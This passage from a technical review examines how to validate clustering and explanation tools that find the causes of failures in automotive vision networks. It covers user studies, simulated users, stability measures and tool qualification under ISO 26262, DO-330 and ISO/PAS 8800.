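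### Known and unknown faults

Coloured heatmap overlays are another common debugging aid. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether these overlays reveal a planted fault. They pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto bamboo forests, then trained a network to tell the animals apart. The network classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal that had appeared on them, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

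One study compared heatmaps from 15 methods with an answer key that put all the weight on the background. This lenient key was adjusted to what each method highlighted when the background was shown alone. Similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. The method that scored 0.98 scored 0.075 on a stricter key that weighted the whole background, so whether it counted as finding the fault depended on the key.

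In a separate experiment, 54 people played quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, the network's predictions and heatmaps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the network for sale.

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
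| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With Integrated Gradients, participants gave the same median rating to the sound network and the one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but many still did not reject the network.

For wrong labels, the automatic measure and the participants disagreed in the opposite direction. The heatmaps hardly changed when a training image had the wrong label, so by this measure they seemed useless for finding the fault. Participants rejected the network anyway, because they could see that its predictions were wrong. They also rejected a network whose final layer had been reset to random values, again because of its predictions. Some types of heatmap barely change after such a reset, including a variant of LRP, the method behind HUDD. Adebayo and colleagues link the problem to rules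 that add up only positive contributions, and the rule that Fahmy and colleagues give for HUDD's linear layers also uses only positive weights.

Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that the participants could judge the predictions because they could recognise dog breeds. An engineer with a HUDD cluster can't rely on the predictions in this way, because she already knows they are all wrong and needs the tool to help her find out why.

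Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues ran a larger study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), that separated people who knew what to look for from people who didn't. They planted an irrelevant signal (a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in one class of training images. They then added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the planted signal, they counted the network as relying on it.

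The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, again rated dog-breed classifiers. The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible irrelevant signals. Participants saw heatmaps, scores for named concepts, influential training images, or only the network's predictions.

None of the explanations helped people who hadn't heard about the signals. Among those who had, only the concept scores helped, and only for visible signals. Yet heatmaps had done well on an automatic test that compared them with a known, visible signal. Another automatic test better predicted the results for the uninformed group. It compared explanations from sound and faulty networks on images without the signal, the only images that someone unaware of the signal would think to inspect. The methods couldn't reliably reveal the fault in that test either.

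An engineer who opens a cluster is in the same position as the uninformed group. The students in the SAFE questionnaire were closer to the informed group because they had a list of possible causes, so their high score may reflect the list as much as the clusters. A tool could help engineers in the same way by suggesting causes for them to judge, but the right cause would have to be among the suggestions. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), for example, computer science graduate students in six debugging sessions marked which of a network's concepts were irrelevant to its task.

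### Simulated users

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations can contain useful information that people fail to see. For each of three planted signals, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They also trained a program on labelled explanations to tell which kind of network had produced them, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. On pictures of simple shapes, the program was right 72–83% of the time when the explanations were heatmaps and 80–89% when they were influential training images.

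The program probably used differences that a person wouldn't notice. If a picture lacks the signal and its class is unconnected with the signal, its heatmap should ideally look the same for both kinds of network, yet the program classified 59–69% of these heatmaps correctly. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that people often can't perceive the information, although they didn't test this. Their result is therefore compatible with the failure of Adebayo and colleagues' participants.

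A program that takes a participant's place in this way is a simulated user. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, developed a general procedure, SimEvals, for deciding which explanations are worth testing on people:

1. The researcher defines a question with a known answer, such as whether a network's training data contained a certain fault.
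2. She collects many examples of exactly the information that a participant would see.
3. She trains a program on some of these examples, with the right answers, and measures its accuracy on the rest.

Unlike a language model that reviews clusters and gives an opinion, a simulated user has to answer questions whose answers the researcher knows.

Chen and colleagues compared programs with people on three tasks. For each of two tasks, they recruited 80 online workers, 20 for each type of information. Each worker practised on 15 questions with feedback and then answered 15 more without it. LIME, SHAP and GAM are methods that show how much each input feature matters to a prediction.

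| Question | Information | Program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would increasing this feature increase the output? | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Did someone replace missing training data with the average? | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

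The large differences between programs also appeared between people. For both, LIME was best on the first question, and SHAP and GAM were best on the second. Small differences didn't appear in people's results. On the first question, the program did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse. Chen and colleagues warn against relying on such small gaps or using the program's accuracy to predict how well people will do.

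The reason is easiest to see by separating the information from the person who uses it. If $I$ is the information shown and $u$ is the right answer, the best accuracy that anyone could achieve from $I$ alone is

$$A^* = \max_g P\big(g(I) = u\big) ,$$

where $g$ is any rule for turning the information into an answer. Apart from luck in the test sample, neither a program nor a person who knows only $I$ can do better than $A^*$. A program that reaches 99.7% shows that $A^*$ is at least about that high. The answer is in the information, but people may be unable to extract it. Even with LIME, the average worker got almost a third of the answers wrong.

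A program's failure is a reason to suspect that $A^*$ is low and that the display lacks necessary information. On the second question, the program with SHAP was right 63.2% of the time when given a single data point, 84% with ten and 99.8% with a hundred. Testing people with a single data point would have wasted participants, so Chen and colleagues showed them 1,000, as scatter plots.

But the program's failure doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the program may have had too few examples or an unsuitable design. People also know things that aren't in $I$. An engineer who sees a dark band across a face may recognise the shadow of a car's roof pillar, but a program trained only on the experiment's images lacks that knowledge.

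A test with a simulated user can also miss the harm that a misleading explanation does. A positive SHAP score for a feature doesn't mean that increasing the feature will increase the output, but people can easily read it that way. The simulated user learned from correct answers, so it could learn to ignore the scores where they were misleading. Workers with SHAP did worse than those with no explanation. That difference may be due to chance, but a tool that encourages false conclusions could still pass a simulated test and then mislead engineers.

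For failure clusters, a program simulating a user could take five images from a cluster and predict whether the network will fail on a new image. A second program would get five random failures instead. If the first program did no better, the clusters would probably add little useful information. The researcher would have to train and test the programs on different networks, because a program trained and tested only on GD could learn GD's weaknesses and ignore the clusters. That makes the test a lot of work, but it would still require far fewer engineers than the user study it might make unnecessary.

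### Which measures people have tested

The studies above support some substitute measures much better than others.

| Claim | Measure | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Variance reduction | Students could usually name the shared trait in SAFE's clusters, but saw no low-scoring clusters |
| Cause | Coherence, as evidence of a real weakness | No clear link with correct descriptions in Johnson and colleagues' study |
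| Cause | Closeness to unsafe values | Untested, because these values supplied the questionnaire's answer key |
| Cause | Recovery of planted faults | Two benchmarks rank Domino and PlaneSpot differently, and only one agrees with people |
| Cause | Failures on new images under SEDE's rules | Not compared with people's own descriptions |
| Use | Share of images to inspect | Students could name a trait from five images, but nobody measured the time saved |
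| Use | Accuracy after retraining | Not compared with engineers' performance in the HUDD, SAFE or SEDE evaluations |
| Use | Accuracy of simulated users | Large differences carried over to people on the tasks that Chen and colleagues tested |

HUDD and SAFE, unlike SEDE, leave the explanation to the engineer, so the description to test is the one she writes after looking at a cluster. Johnson and colleagues' experiment is the best example to follow for this test, and simulators would make it easier to repeat because they can render new images that fit each description.

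The evidence is weakest on whether people can use the tools' results in a safety analysis. Attaoui and colleagues report that experts at IEE, including safety engineers and chief technology officers, confirmed the quality and usefulness of SAFE's results over several meetings. That is encouraging, but the meetings didn't produce a success rate to compare with a cluster's score. Participants in the experiments named traits, wrote descriptions, rated networks or answered questions about them, but none had to estimate how often drivers would meet a dangerous condition or decide whether a car needs a second camera.

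## Criteria for calling a tool valid

To decide whether a tool is valid, a researcher asks whether the experiments support the paper's claims, while a supplier's safety engineer asks whether a mistake by the tool could end up in a car without anyone noticing. A tool that does well on one of these questions may still do badly on the other.

### Four kinds of validity

Software engineering papers usually end their evaluation with a list of threats to four kinds of validity. Internal validity is whether the result came from the cause the researchers name. External validity is whether the result would hold in other cases, and conclusion validity is whether the statistics support it. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. The SEDE paper briefly discusses all four.

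Fahmy and colleagues list SEDE's dependence on HUDD as a threat to internal validity, since poor clusters would lead to poor descriptions. They respond that images within HUDD's clusters had similar characteristics in earlier experiments. But those experiments measured simulated images from other networks, and even there the OC clusters did poorly. SEDE's clusters contain real photographs without simulator settings, so the earlier results don't show how similar those photographs are. A blind review of the 31 clusters would address the threat better.

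The SEDE paper argues for external validity on the grounds that the networks perform both classification and regression, the tasks are common in the car industry, and the two simulators differ in realism and number of settings. However, all three networks process images of faces, because IEE had no industrial case with road images. A road scene contains many objects, and a simulator for it needs far more settings than the 13 or 23 that SEDE searched, so it is hard to predict from the face results how well the searches would work on road scenes.

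To support conclusion validity, Fahmy and colleagues cite repeated runs and tests that don't assume normal distributions. The tests are fine, but the repeated runs cause a problem. After 25 hours on HPD-F, SEDE's first search had produced suitable images for 70% of the clusters, compared with 40% for NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm (p = 0.012). That p-value is based on counting four runs on each of HPD-F's ten clusters as 40 independent trials. Since the percentages correspond to seven and four clusters out of ten, it looks as though each search succeeded on a given cluster either in all four runs or in none. Comparing clusters instead of runs gives p = 0.37. More runs on the same cluster can show that a search is reliable, but not that it would do better on other clusters.

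Fahmy and colleagues' argument for construct validity covers each measure, including the circular use of heatmap distance, but leaves out readability. They list "readable descriptions" as a main claim in the abstract, yet none of their five research questions measures readability. An expression with several alternatives and limits on 13 parameters could do well in every experiment and still be very hard to read. They could have counted the conditions in each expression, or asked a few people to pick out the images that satisfy it.

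### Do the measures agree with one another?

Attaoui and colleagues didn't base their evaluation of SAFE on a user study because safety experts generally have no training in neural networks, and people who know neural networks, such as recent graduates, are typically not safety experts. They relied instead on what they call reflective indicators. In measurement theory, these are visible effects of a quality that nobody can observe directly, as fever and aching are effects of flu. If several indicators reflect the same quality, they should rise and fall together.

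Two of the indicators of the tool's effectiveness are coherence and accuracy after retraining. Coherence is the share of clusters in which the variance of at least one parameter fell by 90%. The table compares SAFE with HUDD on both indicators, in percentage points.

| Network | SAFE's lead in coherence | SAFE's lead in accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| GD | 7 | 0.51 |
| OC | 71 | 1.88 |
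| HPD | 8 | 1.45 |
| FLD | 5 | 3.94 |

The network with the largest lead in accuracy has the smallest lead in coherence. FLD had a lot of room for improvement, but so did HPD. Four networks are too few to rule out a connection between the two indicators, but they give no reason to treat a good score on one as evidence of a good score on the other.

Attaoui and colleagues also consider whether their list of unsafe values might be incomplete. They argue that a missing value would produce clusters without a clear cause, and that they saw no such clusters. Yet by their definition, 14% of GD's clusters and 10% of HPD's were not explanatory in the median run.

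### Seven criteria for a failure-analysis tool

The four kinds of validity apply to an experiment. A supplier choosing a tool also needs to know what the tool should achieve.

| Criterion | Requirement | Most direct measure | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | The images in a cluster share a trait | Variance reduction; purity with planted faults | Traits that nobody recorded or planted |
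| Right cause | The trait makes the network fail | Failure rate on new images with and without the trait | Causes that the simulator can't render |
| No missed cause | Every important cause has a cluster | Coverage of planted faults, by size | Natural causes unlike the planted ones |
| Few duplicates | One cause doesn't fill many clusters | Clusters per planted cause | Duplication among natural causes |
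| Stability | Small changes in the data don't change the result | Agreement between repeated clusterings | Whether the result is right |
| Bearable effort | Engineers can afford to use the tool | Timed inspection; computing time and memory | Effort in long-term use |
| Use in risk assessment | Engineers can estimate exposure and choose a countermeasure | Exposure estimates compared with known frequencies | Whether engineers would reach the same decisions at work |

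Improving a tool on one criterion can make it worse on another. Smaller clusters, for example, are usually more coherent, but they create duplicates and more work. In a safety analysis, a missed cause is normally worse than a duplicate, so an average over the seven criteria would be misleading.

Published evaluations provide the least evidence on the last criterion. Researchers could test part of it for SEDE without engineers, because a SEDE expression defines a region of simulator settings. A program can calculate how often drivers enter that region from records of how they hold their heads. HPD-F failed on about 94% of new images from its worst region. If drivers spent 2% of their time there, the region would account for errors in about 1.9% of camera frames. For HUDD and SAFE, an engineer must first describe the cluster in words, and her estimate of how often it occurs will depend on her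 description.

Computing time and storage are easier to compare. Attaoui and colleagues report that SAFE needed 176 seconds to extract the features of GD's new images and 74 megabytes to store them. HUDD's heatmaps took 65 minutes and nearly 79 gigabytes. An engineer can repeat SAFE's analysis within minutes, which matters a good deal for checking stability.

### Stability

The SAFE results cover ten trainings of every network except FLD.

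| Network | Failures per run | Fewest clusters | Median | Most clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 4,967–6,290 | 14 | 25 | 31 |
| OC | 409–557 | 21 | 26 | 33 |
| HPD | 1,371–2,089 | 20 | 24 | 30 |
| TSR | 2,239–2,698 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| OD | 758–933 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For the gaze network, one run produced more than twice as many clusters as another. Attaoui and colleagues split the images into new training and test sets for each run, so both the network and its failures changed, and the ten gaze networks may really have had different weaknesses. But the share of failures that counted as core points, the images in dense regions from which SAFE grows its clusters, also varied from 46% to 92%. That suggests SAFE's automatic thresholds differed considerably between runs. The experiment can't separate the effect of changes in the network from that of an oversensitive tool.

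HUDD's stability is unknown because Attaoui and colleagues ran it only once per network. Its 16 clusters for GD could be typical or at one end of a range as wide as SAFE's.

The number of clusters is a poor measure of stability anyway. A better one is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which compares two clusterings of the same images pair by pair. Let $N$ be the number of pairs of images, $A$ the number that the first clustering puts together, $B$ the number that the second puts together, and $S$ the number that both do. Then

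$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S-E}{\tfrac12(A+B)-E}, \qquad E=\frac{AB}{N},$$

where $E$ is the value of $S$ expected by chance. The index is 1 if the clusterings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than chance would produce.

Suppose a tool sorts 12 failures into six dark images and six with a turned head, so that $N=66$ and $A=30$. A second run splits the dark images into two groups of three and leaves the others alone. Then $B=S=21$ and the ARI is 0.72, so this run largely reproduced the original result despite the extra cluster. A third run finds two clusters of six, but each contains three dark images and three turned heads. Now $B=30$, $S=12$ and the ARI is −0.10, so this run did not reproduce the original result even though it found the same number of clusters.

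To test the tool alone, a researcher should keep the network and its failures fixed. She removes a random 10% of the failures, clusters the rest and compares the result with the original clusters, then repeats this 100 times. HUDD's slow distance calculations are no obstacle to this test. Removing some images leaves the distances between the others essentially unchanged, so she can reuse the same table of distances. (HUDD's rescaling of the heatmaps might shift them slightly.)

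The evaluator should also report how often each cluster reappears when some failures are removed at random. Clusters from rare causes are likely to reappear less often. If a cluster has ten images and the minimum size is ten, losing any one of them turns the rest into noise. Removing a random 10% of the failures would break up such a cluster about 65% of the time, assuming the minimum stays at ten. An engineer would want to know that the cluster is fragile, but she shouldn't discard it for that reason, since the condition behind it may still be dangerous.

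When the network changes, comparing causes is more useful than comparing images. Suppliers retrain their networks often, and each time the safety analysis may need revising. If reported causes appear and disappear between analyses, engineers have to find out whether the network improved or the tool missed something. SAFE's clusters for HPD covered between six and eight of the ten unsafe values, depending on the run.

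SEDE's rules are another source of instability. Fahmy and colleagues ran the first search four times per cluster to compare algorithms, but report the accuracy of only one expression per cluster. A repeat run might put the head-angle threshold at 40 degrees instead of 50, which could change the exposure estimate considerably.

Stability is not evidence that a tool is correct. A program that sorted failures by their correct label would return the same groups every time but might reveal nothing about what caused the failures.

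### Who sets the thresholds

A criterion can serve as a test only once someone sets a threshold for passing it. Taken together, the HUDD, SEDE and SAFE papers treat a 50% reduction in variance as a standard, except when clusters fall short of it. The HUDD paper calls its own 50% threshold arbitrary when a cluster narrowly misses it. The SEDE paper then cites the HUDD paper for the claim that 50% is a high reduction. The SAFE paper calls the threshold arbitrary again to explain why no cluster covers two of HPD's unsafe values.

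The four-pixel limit for landmark errors has a better source. Attaoui and colleagues confirm that IEE's engineers suggested it. These engineers know the product and didn't choose the limit to make a clustering tool look good.

A supplier could derive the other thresholds from the product too. For example, it might require the analysis to find any condition that causes errors in at least one frame in 1,000. The gaze network fails on about 4% of its test images. If those images reflected real driving, a condition at that threshold would account for about 2.5% of the failures, or 133 images, so the tool would have to find causes of that size reliably. In the comparison of 99 pipelines, none of those tested on rare causes performed well on causes below 5%, so on that evidence none of them would qualify.

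Researchers can't know every supplier's requirements, but they can publish results for a range of thresholds. The HUDD and SAFE papers do this for variance reduction, from 0% to 90%, but not for closeness to unsafe values. A supplier should still choose its own threshold before it looks at the results.

### Tool confidence in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers software tools in part 8, clause 11. The clause applies to analysis tools as well as compilers, according to itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)*. Engineers first evaluate how much confidence a tool needs and then, if necessary, qualify it by gathering evidence that it is trustworthy enough.

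Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, describe the evaluation. For each use of a tool, engineers ask two questions about its tool impact:

1. Can a failure of the tool put a safety-related fault into the product?
2. Can a failure of the tool cause a safety-related fault in the product to go undetected?

If both answers are no, the tool impact is TI1, and otherwise it is TI2. For TI2, the engineers list the ways the tool could fail and the steps in their process that would prevent or reveal each failure. They then rate tool error detection. As Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* sets out, TD1 stands for high confidence that someone or something will prevent or detect the error, TD2 for medium confidence, and TD3 for everything else. The two ratings give the tool confidence level (TCL):

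| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. Tools at TCL2 and TCL3 do, and the standard lists four methods:

- confidence from earlier use of the tool
- an evaluation of the process by which its makers developed it
- validation, which means testing the tool against its requirements
- development of the tool according to a safety standard

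The choice of qualification method depends on the product's safety level. At TCL3, the standard highly recommends relying on earlier use or evaluating the tool's development process for the two lower levels, ASIL A and B, and validating the tool or developing it to a safety standard for ASIL C and D. At TCL2, it highly recommends the last two methods only for ASIL D.

Validation is probably the only realistic method for a research prototype such as HUDD, which has no long record of use in comparable projects and would be expensive to rebuild to a safety standard. But testers need specific requirements, and "finds the root causes" is too vague to test. They would need something like the seven criteria with thresholds.

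### The same tool in two processes

Suppose a supplier uses SAFE to find the conditions under which its gaze network fails. The clusters don't become part of the product, so the answer to the first question is no for this use. The answer to the second is yes, because a dangerous condition without a cluster may never enter the safety analysis. The tool impact is therefore TI2.

To list possible failures, Wildmoser and colleagues take each output of a tool and combine it with guide words such as "too few", "too many" and "wrong". Applied to clusters, this gives:

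| Guide word | Failure | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | A cause has no cluster | Nobody considers the hazard |
| Too many | One cause fills several clusters | Engineers waste time and may skim past another cause |
| Wrong | A cluster mixes causes or suggests an irrelevant one | Engineers choose the wrong countermeasure |

These failures correspond closely to low coverage, high duplication and low purity in the experiments with planted faults.

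In the supplier's first process, engineers look at five images per cluster and never see the other failures. If SAFE discards a rare cause as noise, no later step is designed to find it. Tool error detection is therefore rated TD3, which puts the tool at TCL3, so it needs qualification.

In its second process, engineers still inspect every failure and use the clusters only to organise their notes. If the supplier has high confidence in the inspection, the rating is TD1 and the same program needs no qualification. But the tool's developers built it because manual inspection is error-prone and engineers may overlook causes. If so, inspection gives medium confidence at best, which means TD2 and TCL2. Engineers who have already seen the clusters may also look less carefully for anything else. Inspecting every image also takes the time that the tool was meant to save.

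As a compromise, the supplier could inspect the clusters plus 300 random failures, which would add about 50 minutes at ten seconds per failure. A cause behind 1% of the failures would have a 95% chance of appearing in the sample, but one behind 0.1% would have a 26% chance. The supplier might reasonably claim TD2 for common conditions, but would struggle to justify it for the rarest ones.

Retraining needs its own evaluation. SAFE's choice of training images affects the network, so a bad choice could introduce a fault into the product. But the supplier can test the retrained network on independent images before release, which is a much better safeguard than any available for a missing cluster. A tool could therefore need qualification for analysis but not for retraining.

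### Tool qualification in aviation

*Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262* notes that safety standards differ in how they establish confidence in tools. In aviation, the main document is DO-330, which the US standards organisation RTCA published in 2011 to accompany DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. A tool needs qualification if it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output.

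Tool qualification has five levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software is assigned a level from TQL-1 to TQL-4, depending on how serious a failure of that software would be. A tool is normally assigned TQL-5 if the worst it can do is fail to detect an error. It moves up to TQL-4 for the two most critical classes of software if the manufacturer also relies on its output to drop other verification or development steps.

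By analogy, a clustering tool that only replaces the inspection of failures would be rated TQL-5. If the manufacturer also cancelled low-sunlight tests because no cluster involved low sunlight, the tool could be rated TQL-4. Neither is close to the strictest level, but under ISO 26262 the same tool can reach TCL3, the most demanding level, because the rating depends on whether anyone would catch the tool's errors and treats missing a fault the same as creating one. Car suppliers could also usefully ask a question from the aviation rules, namely which other checks engineers dropped because they trusted the tool.

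### Guidance for machine learning

ISO 21448:2022 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a gaze network misreads turned heads. Fahmy and colleagues cite clause 7 of its 2019 predecessor as the source of the task their tools support, which is identifying the events that trigger such failures. The standard is mainly about the vehicle's functions, so it is more useful for justifying the need for a clustering tool than for deciding when to trust one.

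ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts both standards to AI in vehicles. Clause 13, on safety analysis, includes a part on analysis based on test results, where HUDD and SAFE would fit. Clause 15 covers confidence in development frameworks and in tools that support the AI safety life cycle. Vehicle-level hazard and risk analysis is outside its scope and stays with the older standards. An engineer who finds a cause in a cluster and then estimates exposure to it therefore works under more than one document.

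The rules for tools that use AI are less settled. ISO (2024) states that it gives no specific guidelines for them. SAFE is one such tool because it uses a neural network to describe the images. Validas' *ISO/PAS 8800* says that the principles of clause 11 in ISO 26262-8 apply directly to machine-learning tools. That is a sensible reading, though Validas works in tool qualification and has a commercial interest in it. ISO lists the 2024 document as due for revision, which may fill the gap.

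ISO/PAS 8800 also doesn't set detailed requirements for an acceptable level of risk, because AI applications vary too much and change too fast. It focuses on how to build an assurance argument, a structured case that the system is safe enough, for each project. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through an example for an object-detection network. In an assurance argument, a claim like "we have found the main causes of failure" would need evidence about the tool that found them.

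The August 2024 ISO draft lists attention and saliency maps among its training safety measures, and HUDD's heatmaps come from a closely related technique. The listing doesn't validate HUDD, because HUDD's usefulness depends on what it does with the heatmaps.

### From average quality to unnoticed errors

Research papers usually report a tool's average performance across a few networks, but a supplier needs to know how well the tool works on its own network. The best of the 99 pipelines compared had an average purity of 94%, but only 80% on the network that detects children in rear seats.

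Even perfect results from a small experiment leave room for many errors. The pipeline based on Inception-V3 covered all 29 planted causes. With no misses in 29 attempts, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of misses is

$$1-0.05^{1/29}\approx 9.8\% .$$

The tool could therefore still miss almost one cause in ten. To bring the limit on its miss rate below 1%, it would have to find 299 planted causes without a miss. Even then, the limit would not necessarily hold for the causes that matter, because the planted causes are not a random sample of them.

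Wildmoser and colleagues define a tool failure as an unexpected output, such as when a compression program corrupts a file. Anyone can detect that failure by comparing the result with the original file. But if SAFE discards nine images of an unusual eye position as noise, the program may have worked as its developers intended. Testing the code against its specification would reveal no error, even though the supplier would have missed a hazard. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 separate malfunctions from inadequate designs in vehicles, and suppliers need the same distinction for their analysis tools.

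SAFE also sets its thresholds from the data, so the same version can behave differently on each network. A supplier can't assume that a validation on gaze images holds for traffic signs, or even for a later gaze network.

One remedy is to validate the tool every time it is used. Before clustering, someone outside the analysis team adds planted failures to the real ones, with several causes at each of three sizes, such as 10, 30 and 100 images per cause. If the tool finds the causes with 30 or more images but misses those with 10, the engineers need another way to look for causes behind fewer than about 30 of the 5,371 gaze failures. The supplier would then have evidence about this network and this run, and the engineers would learn of a failed check before they relied on the clusters. The limit for natural shadows is probably higher than 30 images, because planted blur and masks are easier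 to find.
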